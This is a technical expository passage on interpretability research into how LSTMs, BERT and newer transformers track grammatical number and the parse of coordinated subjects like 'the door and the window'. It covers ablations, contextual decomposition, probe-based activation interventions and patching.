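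One member of the group, unit 1150, had an especially clear pattern. Its activity stayed high from the subject to the main verb and then dropped sharply, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between. Its weights to the number units' forget gates were exceptionally positive compared with those of other connections, and its weights to their input gates were exceptionally negative. While unit 1150 is active, it pushes the number units to keep the stored number and ignore new nouns. When its activity drops, they can take in a new number. Lakretz and colleagues call these signals a "remember flag" and an "update flag".

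The evidence for unit 1150 is less direct than for the number units. Removing it alone didn't reduce accuracy to chance on the difficult sentences. Only the two number units consistently had that effect. The evidence for unit 1150's role comes from its activity, its connections and the effect of removing the whole group.

The network also has at least ten short-range number units, which encode the number of the most recent noun. After "The boy near the cars", they encode a plural. Removing them, with or without the two long-range units, made the network worse on the easy sentences. Lakretz and colleagues found that the long-range units almost always held the correct number even when the network chose the wrong verb, possibly because the short-range units had outweighed them. The researchers left this interaction to later work.

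One LSTM can thus contain both a mechanism that follows the subject across intervening words and one that follows the nearest noun. Finding that a network represents structure doesn't rule out that it also uses simple heuristics, or vice versa. Both mechanisms contribute to the same prediction, since plural expectation is a weighted sum of all the units in the upper layer.

For coordination, the short-range units amount to the nearest-noun rule, so they can explain success in the critical condition but not the plural after "The door and the window". The singular unit doesn't obviously help either, because it would have stored the number of "door", which gives the wrong answer. The Wikipedia LSTM still gives the plural a higher probability, so some other part of its processing must turn two singular nouns into a plural.

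"And" can't always push the network toward a plural verb, though it is the obvious source of that effect. The network got 98.7% right on sentences like "The boy openly and deliberately greets", in which "and" joins two adverbs. Without the singular unit, accuracy on these sentences fell to 82%. Distance from the subject is a more likely explanation for this drop than a plural push from "and" that the singular unit normally resists, because accuracy with plural subjects fell by a similar amount without the plural unit.

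Lakretz and colleagues tested only subjects with a single head noun. Ablating the plural unit on sentences like "The door and the window near the car are" would help show where the network stores the number of a coordinated phrase. The phrase "near the car" is needed because it makes the short-range units favor the singular. If the ablation hurt performance as much here as in "The boys near the car greet", the network would probably be storing the number of a coordinated phrase in the same place as that of a plural noun. That would be evidence of a phrase-level feature, though the network might still have computed the number from "and" without grouping the words.

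### The same mechanism in Italian

These results came mainly from one English network, although Lakretz and colleagues report that the key findings held for retrained versions. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) tested 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their starting weights. In 19 of them, the most important unit stored grammatical number in the same general way. In seven of those, a single unit handled both singular and plural, with positive values for one and negative values for the other.

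The Italian study also included sentences with two clauses, such as "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows". In the network the researchers examined most closely, the number unit's activity returned to about zero after "says", and the unit then stored the number of "friend". The control sentences have the same arrangement, with "I think that" before a new subject. An LSTM can therefore clear one subject's number and store another's at the right point, at least for a single noun.

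The network had more trouble when it had to track two subject-verb agreements at once, as in "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids". The number unit stored the number of "son" until "avoids", and the network had no equally reliable unit for "girl". When "son" and "girl" differed in number, the network did worse than chance on "loves". People also made more errors on the inner verb, but they stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the network does not achieve genuine recursive processing. This limit probably doesn't explain failures on "the door and the window", because An and colleagues' sentences never require tracking two agreements at once.

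### A default for the singular

An ablation shows that a network needs a unit, but it doesn't show how much each word contributes to a prediction. Jumelet and colleagues studied this with contextual decomposition, which splits every hidden state and cell state into two parts. One part, $\beta$, comes from a chosen word or phrase. The other, $\gamma$, comes from everything else. Since $h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$, the scores for the next word also split:

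$$
z_t = D h_t + b_d = D\beta_t + D\gamma_t + b_d
$$

An LSTM passes sums through nonlinear functions, so the effect of each term can't be calculated separately and then added up. For example, tanh(2 − 1) isn't tanh(2) + tanh(−1). The method therefore adds the terms in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes. In this example, adding 2 first changes the result from 0 to 0.96, and adding it after −1 changes the result from −0.76 to 0.76, a difference of 1.52. The contribution of 2 is the average of these differences, 1.24. The same calculation gives −0.48 for −1, and the two contributions add up to tanh(1), which is 0.76.

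The gates require another choice, because they multiply information from different words. In "The boys near the car greet", the plural comes from "boys", but the words after it help determine whether the gates keep that information and when they release it. Jumelet and colleagues counted the product of a gate and its content as part of the subject's contribution when the content came from the subject, even if the gate's value came from other words. Murdoch and colleagues' original version of the method left those products out.

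They could then test which verb the Wikipedia LSTM would choose from the subject's contribution alone. They did the same for the contribution of the bias terms, the numbers in the gate equations that are the same for every sentence.

| Subject | Other noun | Full network | Subject only | Bias terms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | none | 100% | 73.3% | 97.3% |
| plural | none | 100% | 100% | 32.7% |
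| singular | singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% |
| singular | plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% |
| plural | singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| plural | plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% |

A plural subject was always sufficient for a plural verb. A singular subject was less decisive, and much of the support for a singular verb came from elsewhere, including the bias terms. When there was a second noun, the bias terms alone nearly always favored the singular, whether the subject was singular or plural. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network defaults to the singular and requires explicit evidence from the subject to predict a plural verb.

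The singular default is surprising because the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common as the singular forms in the training text. The final bias terms $b_d$ favor the plural on average, as one would expect from the frequencies, but the singular default comes from earlier parts of the network.

Some of the figures depend on details of the method. When the bias terms were always added first, as in the original version, a lone singular subject gave the right verb 100% of the time instead of 73.3%. But the bias terms favored the singular in both versions.

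The Italian study supports a singular default with a different method. Removing progressively more of the important units lowered accuracy on plural subjects followed by a singular noun to about 10%, far below chance, so the damaged networks usually predicted a singular verb. The English ablations are less clear. Removing the plural unit left accuracy at 48.0% on sentences like "The boys near the car", which is closer to guessing than to a default. The singular also can't be only a default in the English network, because the network needs its singular unit for sentences like "The boy near the cars greets".

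Gender had no such default in Italian. Removing the three most important gender units lowered accuracy to about chance (56% and 52% in the two mixed conditions) but not below it. The lack of a masculine default could also explain why the French web-text LSTM has trouble with mixed-gender pairs, although nobody has tested that model for one.

### Could the default explain failures after two singular nouns?

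A coordinated subject with two singular nouns needs a plural verb, but neither noun supplies evidence for one. If a model defaults to the singular without such evidence, its choice of verb would depend on how strongly it has learned to treat "and" as a sign of a plural. This is a hypothesis, since none of these studies decomposed or ablated a network while it processed a coordinated subject.

The weighted sum can express this. It used +1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one. Now let $A$ and $B$ be 1 for a plural noun and 0 for a singular one. The same sum becomes

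$$
E = (k - w_1 - w_2) + 2w_1A + 2w_2B
$$

In the original form, each singular noun counts against the plural, whereas in the new form singular nouns contribute nothing and the constant in brackets is the expectation of a plural verb when neither noun is plural. The two forms predict the same verbs in every case, so only evidence from inside the network could favor one over the other. Jumelet and colleagues' results suggest that the Wikipedia LSTM is between the two, because singular nouns contribute, but less decisively than plural ones.

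Suppose the constant in brackets is $d + c$, where $d$ is negative and represents the singular default, and $c$ is positive and represents the effect of "and". The model then prefers the plural after two singular nouns only if $c$ is larger than $|d|$. If $d$ is −3 bits and $c$ is 2 bits, "the door and the window" scores −1 bit, so the model prefers "is". If making the first noun plural adds 3 bits, "the doors and the window" scores 2 bits, so the model prefers "are".

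The ActionLSTM roughly fits this pattern. In the simple sentences with "and", it failed only after two singular nouns, the most common combination in its training text. A default could explain why so many examples made so little difference, since the Wikipedia LSTM's default also conflicts with the frequencies in its training text.

However, a default can't explain the failures by itself. Jumelet and colleagues found the singular default in the Wikipedia LSTM, which is also the English model that correctly handles two singular nouns joined by "and". They report similar results for the One Billion Word LSTM, which fails on the same sentences. If the hypothesis is correct, the two models must differ in the strength of the default or the effect of "and", but nobody has compared either. Nobody has measured a default in the models trained on the Penn Treebank, where most of the failures occur.

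Contextual decomposition could test the hypothesis directly by measuring the contributions of "door", "and", "window" and the bias terms in both LSTMs. A simpler test would use nouns with the same singular and plural form, as in "The sheep and the deer are". If a model fails after "the door and the window" because singular nouns push it toward "is", it should do better with "sheep" and "deer", but if it fails because it lacks evidence for a plural, it should do about as badly with both pairs.

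## Changing the parse inside a model and watching the verb

An and colleagues could change the parse of "the door and the window" only by changing the words before it, so a model might respond to the word "fixed" without building a tree. Researchers can instead keep every word the same and change the model's internal state. If they shift an activation from one parse to the other and the model's verb changes to match, the words in the sentence can't have caused the change.

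### One sentence with two parses

This test requires a sentence that is ambiguous even when it is complete except for the verb. Mycal Tucker, Peng Qian and Roger Levy wrote 243 of them for *What if This Modified That?* (Qian and Levy had also worked on the 2019 coordination study). One example is:

> The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling.

"Were" would describe both the boy and the dog, and "was" only the dog. Each sentence has five open positions with three possible words in each, giving 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The nouns are always singular, so a rule based only on their number gives no basis for choosing "were". A switching rule can't account for "were" either, because there is no second opening to trigger the switch.

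The two parses differ in which words they link. The table uses a common format in which a tree links words directly and "falling" is the center of its clause. Distance is the number of links between two words, and depth is the number of links between a word and the main verb, "saw".

| Measure | Joint subject ("were") | New clause ("was") |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from "boy" to "dog" | 1 | 3 |
| Distance from "saw" to "boy" | 2 | 1 |
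| Distance from "dog" to "falling" | 2 | 1 |
| Depth of "boy" | 2 | 1 |
| Depth of "dog" | 3 | 2 |

### From a probe to an altered activation

Tucker, Qian and Levy tested BERT-large, a transformer trained to fill gaps in sentences. A transformer computes a new vector for every word at each layer, so a researcher can stop after layer $k$, change the vectors and let the remaining layers finish the job. Their procedure has four steps:

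1. Train a probe at each layer to predict either distances or depths, using 5,000 entries from the Penn Treebank.
2. Run BERT on the ambiguous sentence up to layer $k$ and save the activations, $z$.
3. Choose one of the two trees and change $z$ by gradient descent until the probe's predictions fit that tree as well as they can.
4. Run the remaining layers on the changed activations, $z'$, and compare the probabilities of the singular and plural verbs.

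The simplest distance probe multiplies the difference between two words' vectors by a learned matrix $B$ and takes the squared length of the result:

$$
\hat{d}(i,j) = \lVert B(z_i - z_j)\rVert^2
$$

The researchers also trained distance probes with two and three layers, which can compute more complicated functions. In step 3 the probe's weights stay fixed and only the activations change. Starting from $z' = z$, each update is roughly

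$$
z' \leftarrow z' - \eta\,\nabla_{z'}L\big(f(z'),\,p\big)
$$

where $f$ is the probe, $p$ is the chosen tree, $L$ measures how badly the probe's predictions fit that tree, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The updates stop once $L$ has failed to improve for 5,000 steps. The result is called a counterfactual embedding, because it stands for what the activation would have been if the sentence had had the other parse.

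Tucker, Qian and Levy compared three runs of BERT on each sentence: one with the original activations, one with the activations moved toward the joint subject, and one with them moved toward the new clause. They considered only five words for the gap ("was", "is", "were", "are" and "as") and rescaled those words' probabilities to sum to 1.

The three-layer distance probe gave the clearest results. Moving the activations toward the joint subject made the plural verb significantly more probable than in the original run at layers including 6 to 14. At layers 4 to 21, the plural verb was more probable after this change than after a change toward the new clause. The method also worked on a second kind of ambiguity. In "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", the missing word can be an adverb such as "immediately" or a new subject such as "she", and changing the parse in the activations shifted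 BERT's prediction toward the kind of word that fit that parse.

Depth probes predicted depths well but had no consistent effect on the verb. Tucker, Qian and Levy concluded that BERT uses something like tree distance. The table suggests a simpler reason to expect weak results from depth. The depths of "boy" and "dog" each change by only one, and they don't specify which words belong together.

All 243 sentences come from one template and a set of fifteen words. The significance tests therefore show that the effect is consistent within this template, but they provide little evidence about other sentences with "and".

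### Redundant copies of the same information

The researchers found almost nothing when they applied the same method to a second BERT model, which was further trained to answer questions. The layer where they inserted the new activations mattered more than the parse those activations encoded. They took this as a sign that the model might not use syntax.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, showed that this conclusion was premature. A model may store the same syntactic information in several places, and the probe may rely on a copy that the model doesn't use. Suppose an activation has two entries, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which are both +1 for a joint subject and −1 for a new clause. The model's plural expectation is $2z_1$ bits, but the probe reads only $z_2$. Gradient descent toward the new clause then changes (1, 1) to (1, −1),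 which changes the probe's output but leaves the plural expectation at 2 bits. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the parse. If the probe read the average of the two entries, gradient descent would change both equally, to (−1, −1), and the expectation would fall to −2 bits.

Tucker and colleagues tested whether BERT has such copies by splitting each word's 768-entry vector at layer 4 into halves and estimating how much information each half carries about the word's depth in the tree. The estimates are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

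| Model | First half | Second half | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

If the halves carried separate information, the figures for the original BERT would add up to 4.8 nats, but the whole vector carries only 2.7. Most of what one half contains is therefore in the other half too. (The estimates are lower bounds, so the exact amount of overlap is uncertain.)

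The remedy is a dropout probe. During training, dropout sets a different random part of the probe's input to zero for each batch of examples. A probe that relied on one copy of the information would fail whenever that copy was missing, so it learns to use them all. Tucker and colleagues switched the dropout off before altering any activations.

In the original BERT, this made the effects on the masked verb much larger, and depth probes now worked too. Their earlier failure was therefore at least partly due to the probes themselves, and the claim that BERT uses distance rather than depth no longer holds.

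Changing the parse also affected the question-answering model. One set of 256 prompts paired sentences such as "The stranger saw the men and the women were tall" with the question "Who was tall?" The answer should start at "the men" if both groups are the subject of "were", and at "the women" if a new clause begins there. When Tucker and colleagues altered layer 2 with an ordinary distance probe, the choice of parse shifted the model's predictions by at most 2%. When the probe had a dropout rate of 0.5, the shift was roughly 20%. Better parsing can't explain the larger shift, because dropout made the probes slightly worse at predicting trees. Longer training helped a little, even without dropout.

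They also used the method to improve the model's answers. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green", the verb "were" shows that the keys are green. Writing the correct parse into layer 4 raised the model's scores on 288 such prompts.

Two other models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, gave null results. Both answered "yes" to every ambiguous prompt, and no alteration moved the probabilities by more than 1%. One of them had trained on examples designed to discourage shortcuts, and it got 99% right on a set of unambiguous prompts of that kind. Inserting the correct parse made no significant difference there either. Tucker and colleagues suggest that neither model uses syntax for this task. Redundancy is less likely to explain these results because the study used dropout probes. But a model that gives the same answer to every ambiguous prompt may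 be too far from its decision boundary for a change of parse to matter.

A study of transformers that predict the next word also found that their use of syntax depends on the task. Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma 2 (about 2 billion parameters) questions about sentences it could easily misread, such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled". It answered 83% of the questions correctly for one type of sentence and 71% for another, but the internal features behind its answers had almost no overlap (0% and 0.2%) with the syntactic features that had determined its next-word predictions.

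### Does the altered activation reveal a mechanism or create one?

The model did not produce the altered activation itself, so the effect on the verb might be an artifact of the alteration. The best reason to doubt this is that the gradient descent only makes the probe's output fit a tree and never uses the verb's probability. An arbitrary disturbance could change BERT's prediction, but there would be no reason for it to make "were" more likely under one tree and "was" more likely under the other.

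Tucker, Qian and Levy also note that adversarial attacks make tiny changes to an image so that a model misclassifies it, whereas both parses of the ambiguous sentences are correct.

The probe could still mistake signs of a plural for coordination, because coordinated subjects take plural verbs in ordinary text. Gradient descent would then add plural information to the activation along with the new tree, and BERT would predict "were" without using the tree. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that one type of syntactic probe made more errors in sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves" when the two nouns had the same number than when they differed, which suggests that the probe used number to match the verb with its subject.

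The question-answering result is a partial reply. "Men" and "women" are both plural, and "were" is correct under either parse, so an extra plural feature wouldn't tell the model whether the men were tall. A direct test for the verb would use a sentence in which grouping the last two nouns calls for a singular:

> The man near the boy and the dog ___ falling.

A sentence that begins "The man near the boy and the dog" can continue with "was falling" or "were falling". The verb is "was" if the man is near both the boy and the dog, and "were" if the dog is falling along with the man. Moving "boy" and "dog" closer together in the model's parse tree should therefore make "was" more probable. The same change should make "was" less probable after "The woman saw the boy and the dog", because the boy and the dog would together be the subject of the next verb. If the change made "were" more probable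 in both sentences, it would be adding a plural rather than changing the parse.

Gradient descent may also push activations outside the range the model normally produces. Tucker and colleagues suspect this happened when they tried to improve answers, because the probes with the most dropout did worse when they pushed the activations furthest.

Activation patching avoids this problem for any single component because it uses only activations the model has produced itself. A researcher runs the model on two sentences that differ in one respect, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the prediction changes. This requires no training, but the combination of copied and original activations can still be unusual.

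Many recent studies use a method in between, called distributed alignment search, or DAS. It also takes activations from two sentences, a base $b$ and a source $s$, but it replaces only the part of $b$ that lies along one learned direction $a$ (a vector of length 1):

$$
b' = b + \big((s-b)\cdot a\big)\,a
$$

DAS chooses the direction that best makes the model predict the source sentence's next word. Unlike the gradient descent used by Tucker, Qian and Levy, DAS is trained on the outcome it is meant to explain. It is therefore more likely to find a direction that changes the prediction but that the model doesn't normally use.

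Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested patching and DAS on sentences with new words and new templates. Patching gave much the same results as before, but DAS did not generalize, and they conclude that it had probably overfitted to its training sentences. By this standard, the 243 ambiguous sentences are a narrow basis for a general claim about "and", even though the probes used with them were trained on varied newspaper text.

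### How to apply the method to an LSTM

All the models that Tucker and colleagues altered were versions of BERT, which reads the words on both sides of a gap. In the test sentence, BERT's input includes "falling", which shows that a verb is missing. An LSTM language model has to predict the verb from "The woman saw the boy and the dog" alone, when the sentence may already be over. Hanna and Mueller exclude models like BERT from their study because such models don't process a sentence word by word. The BERT results show that a network trained on text can use a parse to choose a verb, but they don't settle whether the LSTMs of 2019 did so.

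In the closest experiment on an LSTM, Giulianelli and colleagues used gradient descent to correct the number of a subject. Changing a parse would take a different probe and a different kind of intervention from one used on BERT. BERT's later layers use the vectors of all the words, so an intervention can alter every vector at once, whereas an LSTM passes on only its latest hidden and cell states. In the Wikipedia model, these states contain 2,600 numbers (two layers with two vectors of 650 each), which must encode the parse if the model is going to use it. Changing the saved state for "boy" after the LSTM has processed later words would not affect its prediction of the verb.

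The alteration also shouldn't come right before the verb. At that point, plural expectation is a weighted sum of the upper layer's hidden units, and almost any push in the right direction would change it. A better place is after the second "the", so that the LSTM still has to process "dog" by itself. The experiment could go like this:

1. Collect beginnings in which the parse is fairly clear by then. "The woman saw both the boy and the" joins the nouns, and "The woman saw the boy, and the" most likely starts a new clause.
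2. Train a dropout probe to distinguish the two kinds from the hidden and cell states.
3. Test the probe on beginnings with different cues, such as "The boy and the" and "The boy slept and the". If it fails, it has probably learned to detect "both" or a comma.
4. Run the LSTM on "The woman saw the boy and the", alter its state toward one parse, and then give it "dog".
5. Compare "was" with "were", and repeat everything with "boys" in place of "boy".

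The verb before the nouns is the same in both kinds of training example, so the probe can't succeed by detecting a verb like "fixed". The last step distinguishes a change of parse from a push toward the singular. If the parse moves toward a new clause, the expected verb should no longer depend on whether the first noun is "boy" or "boys". A push toward the singular would make a plural verb less expected in both cases but leave the difference between them. Alterations of the same size in random directions would show how much the verb changes when the LSTM is just disturbed.

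A positive result would be much better evidence than the change from "think that" to "fixed", but a negative result would be harder to interpret, as the question-answering model showed.

### Shared mechanisms for agreement in newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 examine whether a model has one mechanism for many constructions or a separate one for each. This matters for coordination because a model with a general representation of number should treat "the door and the window" much like "the doors".

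Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for units shared across grammatical phenomena in seven transformers with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of the 67 phenomena in BLiMP, they selected the 1% of units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. When they repeated the selection on separate halves of the sentences, 63% to 95% of the units were the same. Removing a phenomenon's units lowered accuracy by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 when they removed random units.

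They then compared three kinds of agreement: subjects with verbs ("the boys greet"), determiners with nouns ("these boys") and pronouns with the nouns they refer to ("the boys ... themselves"). Different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units, but only 6% to 8% with phenomena that don't involve agreement. The models thus seem to use some of the same units for different kinds of agreement, though most of the units are specific to one kind.

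This evidence is weaker than it may appear. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs to make sentences odd in meaning but still grammatical, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to anything unexpected. The effect of removing units also varied from 0.76 points in one model to 20.91 in another. The researchers describe their analyses as primarily correlational, since they removed the units for each phenomenon but didn't test the shared ones separately.

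Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested sharing more directly in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They used DAS to find a direction that changes the verb in one language, for example from "The man near the cabinet is" to "The men near the cabinet are", and then applied the same direction in other languages. They measured success by the change in the log odds of the two verbs, which differs from the change in plural expectation only in the base of the logarithm.

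Across four models and fifteen languages, the directions had significantly larger effects when applied to other languages than in two controls. One control paired the same beginnings with unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run", and the other applied the directions to different constructions. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. Using a different method on 57 languages, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that languages with similar syntax also tend to share more units, so either result is less likely to be an artifact.

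All the agreement sentences in Boguraev and colleagues have a subject with one head noun. A natural extension would be to apply the number direction learned from "man" and "men" to "The door and the window". If setting the value along that direction to singular changed the predicted verb from "are" to "is", the model would be storing the phrase's number in the same form as it stores a noun's. Comparing the values after "I think that the door and the window" and "I fixed the door and the window" would show whether the stored number depends on the parse.

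Other recent studies examine filler–gap sentences such as "I know what she saw", where "what" is the object of "saw" and nothing follows the verb. According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a 2025 study found that a 6.9-billion-parameter transformer shares a representation across seven such constructions. The effects were stronger when both sentences had animate subjects or both had inanimate ones, so the representation wasn't purely syntactic.

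Kumon and Yanaka traced the mechanism in a smaller model of the same family to a few attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Strengthening three of these heads improved the model's judgments of filler–gap sentences. It also improved subject–verb agreement, but only in items where a misleading noun came between the subject and the verb. They suggest that the heads may help track hierarchical structure in general. However, they found no shared mechanism for words like "any" and "ever", which appear in negative and similar contexts, so a transformer doesn't necessarily use one mechanism for what linguists treat as one phenomenon.

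*Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) is the only one of these studies about "and". It starts from the observation that "I know what she looked down and saw" is fine but "I know what he hates art and loves" sounds wrong, even though "what" is the object of only the second verb in both. People's ratings of 33 such verb pairs correlated with the preferences of 25 transformers, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.80.

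The researchers then used DAS to find directions that make the bad sentences behave like the good ones, and measured where other text falls along them. They subtracted the effect of a control direction trained with the answers reversed. They propose that the models represent "and" differently when it links related events, as in "looked down and saw", than when it only lists two things. Both uses join verb phrases, so the finding doesn't show that a model distinguishes joined nouns from joined clauses. But it is evidence that, at least in transformers, "and" doesn't always contribute the same constant.

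### Keeping several parses open at once

A model doesn't have to choose between the parses of "The woman saw the boy and the dog". It can give weight to both, and then the probability of the next word is an average over the parses $s$:

$$
p(w \mid \text{context}) = \sum_s p(w \mid s,\ \text{context})\;p(s \mid \text{context})
$$

Suppose a model gives the joint-subject parse a weight of 0.4 and the new-clause parse 0.6, and that under each parse the correct verb has a probability of 0.5 and the wrong one 0. "Were" then gets 0.2 and "was" gets 0.3, for a plural expectation of about −0.6 bits. If an alteration raises the weight of the joint-subject parse to 0.8, the probabilities become 0.4 and 0.1, and the expectation rises to 2 bits. A change in such weights would produce small, graded shifts like those in BERT, so these shifts could occur without the model holding a single parse before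 or after the alteration.

Hanna and Mueller measured this kind of mixture in Pythia-70m. After beginnings like "The guitarist knew the song", the features for both readings had average activations between 0.27 and 0.41, and more than half of each reading's features were active at a time. They then set the object features to a high value and switched off the features for subjects and for verbs that take a clause. The model had given "was" a higher probability than a full stop as the next word, and this change reversed the order. Changing the same number of random features had no such effect.

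They also trained probes that work on unfinished sentences and could be adapted to LSTMs. Each probe takes the vectors of two words and estimates whether the first depends on the second, the second on the first, or neither. The probes gave both readings a moderate probability at every layer except the last, where they worked poorly.

Researchers can't directly set the number of open parses in an ordinary language model, because the parses are implicit in the activations. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, therefore used recurrent neural network grammars, which build explicit trees. They trained 20 of them and limited each to between 1 and 1,000 parses at a time. They wanted to explain why language models underpredict people's difficulty with sentences like "The girl fed the lamb was upset", where "fed" turns out to mean "who was fed".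 People take over 300 milliseconds longer to read the words from "was" onward than in the unambiguous version, while GPT-2's surprisal predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds.

Models that kept fewer parses showed larger effects, mostly with 2 to 10 parses. With only one, the parses were so poor that the effect nearly disappeared. Even the largest effects were far smaller than the human ones. This may affect the interpretation of An and colleagues' 2019 coordination results, because their parse-trained models also kept a limited set of trees. If the set was too small, a model reading "I fixed the door and the window" could reach the verb having already dropped the parse in which "the window" starts a new clause.

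Timkey and colleagues also removed every correct parse by hand, leaving the models only trees in which the girl was feeding the lamb. "Was" is ungrammatical after "The girl fed the lamb" in all of those trees, yet the models still gave it a probability far too high to match human reading times. The tree therefore doesn't fully determine next-word probabilities, even in a model built to use one.
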